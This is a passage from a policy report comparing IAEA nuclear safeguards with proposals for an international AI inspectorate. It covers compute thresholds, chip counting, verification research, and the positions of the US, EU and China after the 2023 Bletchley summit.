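A MUF of 8 kg would be four standard deviations from zero. Measurement error alone would produce a shortage that large only about once in 30,000 balances, so inspectors would treat it as a possible anomaly and demand an explanation. It would not prove diversion, since somebody might have mislabelled a drum or failed to record some waste.

The invented plant's measurements are more precise than those of many real ones. The agency expects a standard deviation of about 1 per cent in the material balance of a plutonium reprocessing plant. On 800 kg that is 8 kg, so a whole significant quantity could disappear within one standard deviation. The Glossary uses the term "diversion into MUF" for cases where somebody removes material, records the remaining stock honestly and hopes the shortage will pass as measurement error. This is even harder to notice if they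 take a little at a time, so the agency also adds up MUF over several years and looks for a trend. Big plants also need cameras, seals and sometimes continuous inspection, as well as good scales, because such diversion is hard to detect.

### What changed after Iraq

All these methods start from what the state has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme despite having a comprehensive agreement with the agency, and inspectors uncovered it after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA concluded from this, and from later events in North Korea, that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities, to check that a state's declaration was, in the agency's terms, complete as well as correct.

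The Board approved a Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it must tell the agency much more, including details of its nuclear fuel cycle research, its uranium mines, its manufacture and export of specialised equipment, and the use of each building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a site for another purpose, they can ask to see any building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. They can also take swipe samples at places that have never officially held nuclear material.

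Inspectors use these visits to check a selection of places and settle doubts, and the protocol forbids the agency to verify everything mechanically. A state worried about trade secrets can ask for "managed access", which limits what inspectors see but must still let them resolve the question that brought them. The protocol is a separate agreement, and a state that has only the older one does not have to adopt it.

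The agency can therefore say more about some countries than others. If a state has both agreements and nothing looks wrong, the agency may draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, put the number of states with this conclusion at 75, with another 63 still being evaluated. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about countries with little or no nuclear material that still have an early form of exemption from most inspections. Even the broader conclusion is a judgement based on evidence, and the agency accepts that it cannot offer absolute assurance.

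### From the inspectors to the Security Council

When inspectors find a discrepancy, the agency first asks the state to explain it. If the problem breaches the agreement, the inspectors report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* counts the Board's formal finding as a separate step, and at that step the decision passes from technical staff to governments. The Board has 35 member countries. Some have seats because their nuclear industries are the most advanced in the world or in their region, and the others are elected. A finding needs only a simple majority, and no country has a veto.

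The Board can act without proof of diversion. Under the model agreement, it is enough that the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred, so a state cannot protect itself by keeping inspectors away from the evidence. Once the Board finds non-compliance, the Statute requires it to report the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, and to call on the state to remedy the violation. VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, counted only six such cases in the agency's history.

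The agency's own penalties are mild. It can reduce or stop its assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds vote of the General Conference. These measures may worry a country that depends on the agency's help, but they have little effect on one that has built its own nuclear industry. The Security Council decides on economic sanctions and military action, and Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto its resolutions.

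The agency also cannot force its way into a building. It can request a "special inspection" of a place that routine inspections don't cover, but the state has to agree, and if it refuses, the Board can only call on it to comply. North Korea refused such a request in 1993. The Board reported it to the Security Council, but ten years later North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Safeguards had given other countries years of warning, but those countries did not manage to stop the programme. A comprehensive agreement lasts only as long as the state remains in the treaty, so a government willing to leave can lawfully end the inspections.

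Iran is the current case. On 12 June 2025 the Board found it in breach of its agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The Board cited Iran's many failures to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. It also said that the agency's inability to confirm that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council, according to the UK government (2025). Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities later that month. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but the Director General told the Board that they still needed access to the damaged ones and to Iran's stocks of enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). Without that access, nobody outside Iran could measure the closing stock, which the agency needs for its accounting.

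The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after finding it in non-compliance. Gauquelin and Zappei's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described this as the first such referral of Iran in 20 years and noted that inspectors still had no access to key facilities. The Statute says that the Board "shall report" non-compliance but sets no deadline, so governments can choose when to report it. The resolution also backed a diplomatic settlement, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), and Tehran rejected the resolution's legal basis. The Board voted 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and diplomats told Al-Monitor (2026) that Russia, China and Niger had voted against. Russia and China could not stop the Board from sending the case to the Security Council, but either can veto new sanctions there.

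## What an AI inspectorate could have measured

Nuclear inspectors can keep accounts of plutonium because a kilogram taken from a store leaves that store a kilogram short. An AI inspectorate in London would have needed something it could count in the same way, somebody with a duty to declare it, a way to check the declaration, and agreement on what findings counted as a violation.

An AI inspectorate could have counted the specialised chips that do the computing, the data centres that house them, the training runs that produce models, or the finished models, which are files of numbers called weights.

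| Object | Who could declare it | How inspectors could check | What would count as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers and owners | A register of serial numbers; visits to count the chips | A registered chip missing, or an unregistered one found |
| Data centres | Operators | Satellite images, electricity records, visits | A large site that nobody declared |
| Training runs | Developers | Chip logs, power readings, repeating part of the run | An undeclared run, or one above an agreed size |
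| Weights | Developers | Tests on the declared model; no known way to count copies | A forbidden model, or a copy in the wrong hands |

### Counting chips and buildings

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium. Chips process data as centrifuges process uranium, so a data centre is something like an enrichment plant. The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material, but data cannot be weighed or sealed in a drum, so an AI inspectorate would mostly have to count equipment.

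Inspectors can learn less from AI hardware than from nuclear material. A state has to explain missing plutonium, but a company can own 10,000 AI chips for many lawful reasons. Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a model meant to benefit society and one meant for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Chips are also harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

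It is at least possible to count frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings that housed only 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with access to sales records and intelligence could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that further tracing might still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

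Big data centres are easier to find than individual chips because they use so much electricity. A site with 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, draws about 10 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres above that size but are less reliable for smaller ones. The finding about larger sites rests on a single open study. A 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide is probably too low. The IAEA already visits a comparable number of places, so the number of large data centres alone would not have made an AI inspectorate impossible.

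### A worked example

Governments that regulate AI models by size measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written in FLOP. Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose the company achieves 40 per cent of that speed. The total is:

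10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The invented company would pass this threshold on the 29th day. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold for reporting to the US government at 10^26 FLOP, which the same chips would need about 290 days to reach. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

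Neither threshold existed when newspapers reported the idea of a London agency. The Blair and Hague report of June 2023 had suggested that developers declare training runs larger than GPT-4's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the size of that run as 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which the invented company would have passed after 58 days. OpenAI's founders wanted existing models left alone, so they would presumably have set the threshold higher.

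Suppose inspectors visit the company. They can count the chips and establish the dates of the run. At full speed for 90 days, the chips could have done at most about 8 × 10^25 operations, so on these assumptions the inspectors can rule out a run above the American threshold without seeing any company files. They cannot rule out a run above the European threshold of 10^25, because the chips would have passed it at an average of more than about 13 per cent of full speed. To determine whether they did, the inspectors need the company's logs and some reason to trust them.

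Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on figures reported by companies themselves, and that none had set up an independent technical means of checking them. Under the EU's rule and the revoked American one, a company could legally cross the threshold, but it would have committed an offence if it failed to report the run or carry out the duties that followed.

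An agency with power to forbid training would need a stricter threshold, and its advocates disagree widely about where to set it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international control. Four would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The invented company would reach the lowest threshold in under three days and the highest in almost eight years. The highest is 1,000 times the lowest, whereas critics of the IAEA's significant quantities want to cut them by a factor of about eight.

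A low limit also requires precise measurement. If inspectors misjudged the invented company's average speed by five percentage points, their estimate would be wrong by about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times what the strictest proposal allows for an entire model. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with "material unaccounted for" at large plants.

### Checking what the chips had done

Shavit's design, published in March 2023, was meant to go beyond counting. Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including its data, its settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their snapshots and ask the developer for the matching records. They could then repeat parts of the training to check that the records led to those snapshots. Governments would also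 track new chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a large undeclared stock.

Random sampling would be easy, because a large training run leaves traces on many chips at once. Suppose a forbidden run used 1,000 of the company's 10,000 chips, and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those 1,000. The IAEA's formula for sampling containers gives a sample of 23 chips.

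The harder part was getting the chips to keep trustworthy records. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by early 2023, and many lacked the security features that the design needed. Nobody had a finished method for proving that a training record was genuine. Shavit presented the scheme as a high-level design with open problems. Inspectors hired in the summer of 2023 could have counted chips, read electricity meters and asked for documents, but they would have had no reliable way to disprove a company's claim that it was using its chips only to answer customers' questions.

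### Why compute is a poor measure of danger

Even with a perfect record of a model's training compute, inspectors would not have known how dangerous it was. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is today.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. If the number of operations fell at that rate, a developer could match the capability of the model in the worked example after one year with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. The new model would fall below the EU's threshold and receive less legal scrutiny. After two years, 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough.

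Ansari estimates that training compute for frontier systems doubles roughly every six months, so a fixed threshold also catches more and more ordinary models. Some researchers have therefore recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a limit aimed at dangerous abilities has to come down over time. Both positions are reasonable, because an inspectorate should keep raising its threshold if it wants to watch the leading developers and keep lowering it if it wants to stop a particular danger from spreading. The British government's definition of frontier AI, which referred to "today's" models, did not make clear which of these it wanted.

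Lowering the threshold makes more work for inspectors, since it brings in more companies and smaller buildings. An agency could try to slow the fall by restricting research on better methods, but it would then have to police ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors review training methods and data, and acknowledges that it may be hard even to define in an agreement what counts as an improvement in data.

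Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run by training it further on a particular subject, or by letting it do more computing each time it answers a question, a stage called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that thresholds on training compute miss the abilities gained at inference, and that a threshold on inference would also go out of date as algorithms improved. One of the eight proposals acknowledges the problem by setting a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, which also gives inspectors a much smaller quantity to measure.

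The nuclear comparison is weakest for model weights. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortage that eventually appears in the owner's accounts, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Shavit accepted that once a developer had trained a forbidden model, people could copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. The IAEA can ask a state to return nuclear material, but no agency could be sure of recovering every copy of a file. A developer may also publish the weights for anyone to download, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to that. Inspection would have to come before or during training, because it may be impossible to contain the model afterwards.

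The alternative is to measure danger directly by testing the model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that this is not yet a substitute for nuclear measurement because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The paper argues that unless an "IAEA for AI" solves this problem, it would copy the IAEA's institutional form "without its epistemic foundation". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that arms control in general relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards.

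This is a serious objection to an agency that promises to certify models as safe, but less so to one with a narrower job. IAEA inspectors check whether a government can account for its nuclear material, not whether it intends to build a bomb. An AI agency could likewise check that companies had declared their largest training runs and let others judge the danger. Compute would then serve as a rough guide to which models deserved a closer look, which is how the EU uses it.

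### The argument over institutions

By autumn 2023 the nuclear model had many critics. A week before the Bletchley summit, Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, summarised the main objections in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). It reported that some critics thought the IAEA's system was already under strain, and that it would be harder to apply to AI's inputs than to the "highly specific materials required for nuclear power". The article also noted that private companies were building most AI, so any system would have to bind them and would need their knowledge.

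The objection about inputs is only partly right. Data and algorithms are everywhere, but the most advanced chips are highly specific objects. Critics made a stronger point when they said that controlling the chips would not mean controlling the models.

In July Ho and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, had listed the jobs that international bodies might do for AI. They left open whether another grouping would work better, but sorted these jobs into four possible institutions:

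- a commission of experts, similar to the IPCC, to establish what scientists agree on about AI's risks and benefits
- a governance organisation to set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance
- a partnership between governments and companies to give more countries access to advanced AI
- a joint research project on safety, with CERN as one of its models

The paper describes IAEA-style inspection of data centres as the most intrusive thing the governance organisation might do. The group warned that more intrusive monitoring would be harder to get countries to agree to. They also doubted that international standards, which usually take years to write, could keep up with a field in which each year's leading models were outdated and widely available by the next. The London idea had combined several of these jobs.

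Civil aviation offered another model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards and monitors whether states apply them, and a state can close its airspace to flights from countries that fall short. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposed a similar International AI Organization. It would certify jurisdictions by checking whether they had adequate rules for AI and enforced them, and would not inspect individual companies or AI projects.

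The penalties would come through trade. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack explain that members would have to ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also be required to stop exporting specialised chips to them. A few major economies could start the system, and others would have a commercial reason to join. These penalties would be stronger than the IAEA's own mild ones, at least against countries that need the trade. The plan excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which rival governments would have most reason to want inspected.

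Certification would have left much of the measuring to national regulators instead of an international agency. A national regulator cannot enforce a rule on large training runs unless it can find out who is carrying them out, but it can enter a company's premises under domestic law, without a treaty. Certification would have been awkward for Britain in 2023 because the March white paper had ruled out a new AI regulator and put off legislation, leaving assessors very little to certify in the agency's host country.

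Defenders of the nuclear model replied that inspection was more practical than critics supposed because so few companies supply advanced chips. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, noted that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control body, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

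Belfield proposed an International AI Agency that would monitor countries' own regulation, and a separate agreement under which only countries meeting its standards could import the most advanced chips. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers access to technology in return for inspection. It also borrows a good deal from the aviation model, so the two camps disagreed less than their slogans suggested. Belfield expected the agency to grow out of national testing institutes and summits over years or decades, and put trial inspections of data centres in the last of five phases. The London agency would have been called an inspectorate from the start and begun inspections later.

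The supply-chain argument is strong for chips not yet made, but it does not help much with the millions already sold. It also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield acknowledged that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms or new training methods broke the link between capability and concentrated computing power.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the search for a single international AI agency faded in less than a year, as people came to expect several overlapping institutions with different members and tasks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stressed the differences between AI and nuclear technology, even when they borrowed some of the agency's functions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examines the international aviation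 and shipping organisations and concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, expects a future AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems.

### What inspectors could check by late 2026

Research on verification has advanced a good deal since 2023, but it remains well ahead of practice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a framework used by the IAEA and divides the task in two. Inspectors must check that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and that no large-scale computing went undeclared. The IAEA made the same distinction after Iraq, when it began checking whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct.

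They describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Governments could start using the last three fairly quickly, but it is unclear how well they would work. The technical methods could give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expected them to need substantial further research before they could withstand a determined state. Their scheme covers only computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months.

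In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assessed which kinds of agreement governments could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They judged that countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project, because members can see what a shared institution does with their contributions. Countries could not yet verify rules on what happens inside one another's data centres, but probably could after five years. Detailed rules on AI weapons would still be difficult to verify then. On this assessment, the "CERN for AI" of June 2023 would have been much easier to verify than the "IAEA for AI" that newspapers reported alongside it.

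One proposal is meant to let inspectors check a company's work without learning its secrets. Equipment in the company's data centre would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short code that commits the company to a file's contents without revealing them. The company would later send the file to a neutral data centre that the parties had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the file matched the code, run the agreed tests on it and release only the results. Some leading chips already have security features that could produce such codes, and purpose-built network equipment might do the same for other chips, but nobody has yet built the neutral data centre.

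Ansari rated 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they were to use, and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least developed. Inspectors can already visit a data centre. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic. In one set of trials across ten types of model it did so with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator was cooperating. No published study gives the rate of false alarms when training is detected from power use alone. The IAEA knows roughly how often measurement error produces an apparent shortage of nuclear material, and an AI agency would need a similar figure before it accused a government.

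| Check | State of the work | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres and counting chips | Uses existing technology | Almost none, once states agree |
| Estimating a chip's location from how quickly it answers a signal | Feasible in software; needs stronger protection against tampering | Near term |
| Monitoring devices attached to data-centre networks or power supplies | Designs and laboratory tests | Several months at best to build and install; perhaps a few years for a full system |
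| Meters built into new chips | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread |
| Cryptographic proof of a full training run | Measured only on much smaller tasks | No firm date |

The first estimate comes from *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI expects powerful AI built under current conditions to kill everyone, so it has strong reasons to want a treaty to be workable. But less committed researchers agree on this point. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists on-site inspection as an established but invasive method, and describes checking location by signal delay as new but not invasive. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network for these location checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, a tiny fraction of the IAEA's budget.

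The newest technical papers show that the rest is still far from ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design, so far no more than that, for a device that would record all traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips in a way both sides could trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. This addresses the right question, whether a chip is doing what its owner declared, but the test used one chip in a laboratory, and a data centre could have 10,000. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures the computing resources needed to prove mathematically that a computation took place as claimed. It covers inference, a light form of further training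 and small-scale training, and lists seven problems that researchers must solve before such proofs become practical.

Better monitoring would still apply only to chips that inspectors knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten think existing ideas could control declared data centres and track new chips. As the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks, they expect a treaty to fail first at finding undeclared sites. They could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s or their equivalent. The data centre in the worked example has the lower number and could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about two months.

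*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a cruder option for states that do not trust the monitoring. They could switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This is the closest AI comes to a seal on a container, since a chip without power is not training anything. But the chips would also do no useful work, so states would give up much of the economic benefit that the IAEA's bargain was meant to protect.

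Ansari argues that a treaty needs only chips that reveal tampering, not chips that make it impossible. The IAEA holds its seals to the same standard. But someone still has to develop these chips, and companies have to install them in large numbers while a few manufacturers still control the supply. The estimates in the table imply that if work on built-in meters had begun in June 2023, the meters would have become widespread between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2031.

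## Why other governments did not give the role to London

An inspectorate in London would have needed other governments to admit its inspectors and agree to its location. None of them publicly rejected the idea, because no British minister publicly proposed it. The best evidence of their views is what they said about the summit, what they were setting up for themselves, and what they have done since.

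Officials openly confirmed most of the obstacles but almost never gave one as the reason London did not get an agency. Each obstacle therefore has two ratings in the table.

| Obstacle | Evidence that it existed | Evidence that it counted against London |
|---|---|---|
| The United States wanted its own institute | Official statements | Inference |
| American announcements overshadowed the summit | Press reports; officials on both sides denied any tension | Inference |
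| The EU was finishing its own law and working directly with the United States | Public record | Critics' argument |
| Britain had no security cooperation with China, and their AI companies served separate markets | Official statement | Official statement about testing; inference about an agency |
| China wanted the UN to lead | Official statement, through press reports | Inference |
| Britain had no AI law and planned none | Official statements | Critics' argument |
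| Britain's AI industry was much smaller than America's or China's | Press report of published figures | Journalists' analysis |
| A British election was approaching | Press reports | Inference |

### The United States

Biden had backed a British summit in June, but by the time it met, his administration had its own policies to announce. He signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. On 1 November, the first day at Bletchley, his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the United States would set up an AI safety institute, less than a week after Sunak had announced Britain's as the first in the world. According to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech on American policy away from the conference so that it would get more press attention.

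Raimondo told the summit that countries had to find global solutions to global problems, but also that "we will compete as nations". She was speaking about AI in general, but a government that intends to compete in a technology has an obvious reason to keep foreign inspectors away from its leading companies. No American official seems to have said publicly that the administration opposed a London agency, so this motive is an inference.

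Some journalists and analysts saw the American announcements as a snub to Britain. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* described them under the heading "Stealing Britain's thunder". Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the timing was "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead.

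British and American officials denied any tension. A British official said the Americans had told Britain about their institute months before, and that the announcement was timed to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and on its own announcements. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development".

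Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, gave the fullest official account when he appeared before MPs on 8 November. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records him saying that his team had dealt with the White House and the Commerce Department weekly and then daily. He described Raimondo's speech as a "full-throated endorsement" of British leadership.

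There is no good reason to doubt these officials' account of the coordination, but the Americans could coordinate their announcement with Britain and still want their own institute. An American institute was compatible with an international agency, and Belfield later proposed building such an agency out of national institutes. But in practice it meant that American officials would test American models. Most of the leading developers were American, so an agency in London could have done little without the US government's consent.

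In June 2025, less than two years after the American institute was created, President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes his complaint about "censorship and regulations" adopted "under the guise of national security". The centre would still evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It would also represent American interests abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An international inspectorate with power over American models would be very close to the kind of regulation Lutnick wanted the centre to prevent.

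As of March 2026, the centre's areas of work included shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" and tracking competition with China, according to slides from NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it.

The testing continued, however. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. As in Britain, this access was voluntary.

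By November 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which includes Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the centre might tone down its findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money. The White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released the text a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models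 remains hidden*.

### The European Union

The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021 and was close to finishing it in June 2023. It was also dealing directly with the United States through the Trade and Technology Council, which did not include Britain. The two sides had agreed a joint roadmap on AI in December 2022, and they launched three expert groups to carry it out around the time of the council's meeting in Sweden in May 2023.

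Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, wrote the following week that it was unclear what Britain would contribute. His article, which the blog Inforrm republished, also argued that the AI Act would give the EU a "first-mover advantage" in setting a global standard. Companies that sell AI in the EU have to follow the Act wherever they are based, and some will find it cheaper to build one product for all markets than a separate one for Europe. Britain had a smaller market and no comparable rules.

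EU leaders were still friendly to the summit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, came to Bletchley, and Clifford told MPs that she and Sunak used very similar language about the risks. Britain and the EU differed on the general regulation of AI, but he saw "tight alignment" on the safety of frontier models. He also said that von der Leyen had welcomed the planned scientific report because it matched her own call for something like the IPCC.

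Clifford had negotiated for Britain, so he had an interest in stressing agreement. But von der Leyen's choice of the IPCC as a model is informative, because the IPCC leaves governments to make their own rules and the EU was about to have its own rules on AI.

No EU official publicly rejected a London agency, so the EU's reasons can only be inferred. It had spent two years negotiating an AI law that European institutions and national authorities would enforce. It had little reason to give a supervisory role to a former member, particularly one that presented its lighter approach to AI as a benefit of Brexit. The EU has since passed that law, the AI Act, and the Trump administration has revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

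### What 28 countries signed at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration was the one text that Britain got both the United States and China to agree to. The 28 countries that signed it accepted that frontier AI brought shared risks as well as opportunities, and promised to cooperate on research and on reducing the risks. They also pledged to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", which would add to existing arrangements between governments without replacing them.

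According to Clifford, the Declaration was the first shared international statement of what frontier AI was, which had been contentious before the negotiations. It covered catastrophic risks, such as a model helping a terrorist build a biological weapon, and wider harms to society. Countries still disagreed about how far bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects were safety issues, and about whether developers should publish powerful models for anyone to use.

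Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked Clifford whether the Bletchley Declaration was binding. He said it was a communiqué, "the sense of the countries", not a treaty, and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, and many states need their parliament's approval to join one. A country that ignored the Declaration would have embarrassed itself but broken no law. The Declaration did not oblige any government to declare a training run or admit an inspector.

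A treaty was hardly possible in the time available, though this is an inference. Clifford had arrived at the technology department only ten weeks before he gave evidence, and governments had needed almost three years to agree the IAEA's Statute. Clifford did give breadth of membership as a reason for the declaration's vague text, saying in a discussion of Western differences with China that the negotiators "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level".

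Asked about the summit's achievements, he also said that his team would probably have been happy that summer if the main result had been to put AI safety on the international agenda. If that was the aim by late August, the people running the summit were not counting on it to found an agency.

Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro that the Declaration would have no real effect on how governments regulated AI. She thought the EU's draft Act, Biden's order and a new G7 code of conduct all had more substance. She was right about regulation, but China did not help write any of those three texts.

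### China

Britain invited China to Bletchley but never meant to include it in every session. Clifford explained the arrangement when MPs asked about reports that China had refused to sign up to model testing. China took a full part in the first day. The second day had two parallel meetings. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, who agreed, with China's support, to commission the scientific report. Sunak chaired the other, on testing models for threats to national security, and invited only "like-minded" countries. Clifford said there had been no disagreement with China about testing, because Britain had decided early on that discussing it with China would never be appropriate.

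Clifford explained why China was not part of the testing. The testing would be "quite intrusive", and the participating countries had a long record of security cooperation with one another but not with China. He also said that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western companies had none inside it, so each side could test the models that operated in its own territory. The Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked what this meant for the world as a whole. Clifford thought it unlikely that China would ever come under the same testing regime, though he hoped the standards might grow closer. He added, noting that he was not an expert, that China already controlled its AI companies more tightly than any Western country did.

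In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had all signed a joint commitment to test models before release. Clifford's account differs and is more reliable, because he had helped to organise both meetings and was answering a direct question about the point in Parliament. Cuéllar probably confused the testing agreement with the Declaration.

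Clifford was explaining why China missed one meeting, but his reasons apply more strongly to an inspectorate. If British officials thought it inappropriate even to discuss testing with China, they are unlikely to have expected Chinese data centres to admit inspectors from London.

The argument about separate markets is weaker now. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that China promotes its low-cost, open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI. A model that anyone can download does not stay in one market. Western governments may therefore have more reason to want Chinese models tested than they had in 2023, but the lack of security cooperation remains.

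At the UN in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting principles for AI, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). At Bletchley, China's vice-minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, asked for developing countries to have a stronger voice and for AI to be available on open-source terms. He said that China was willing to contribute to "an international mechanism with broad participation". China was therefore open to international institutions for AI, but an agency that Britain designed with its closest allies would not have had the broad participation Wu described.

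In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and eight more joined soon afterwards. The 37 countries, listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain, India or any EU member.

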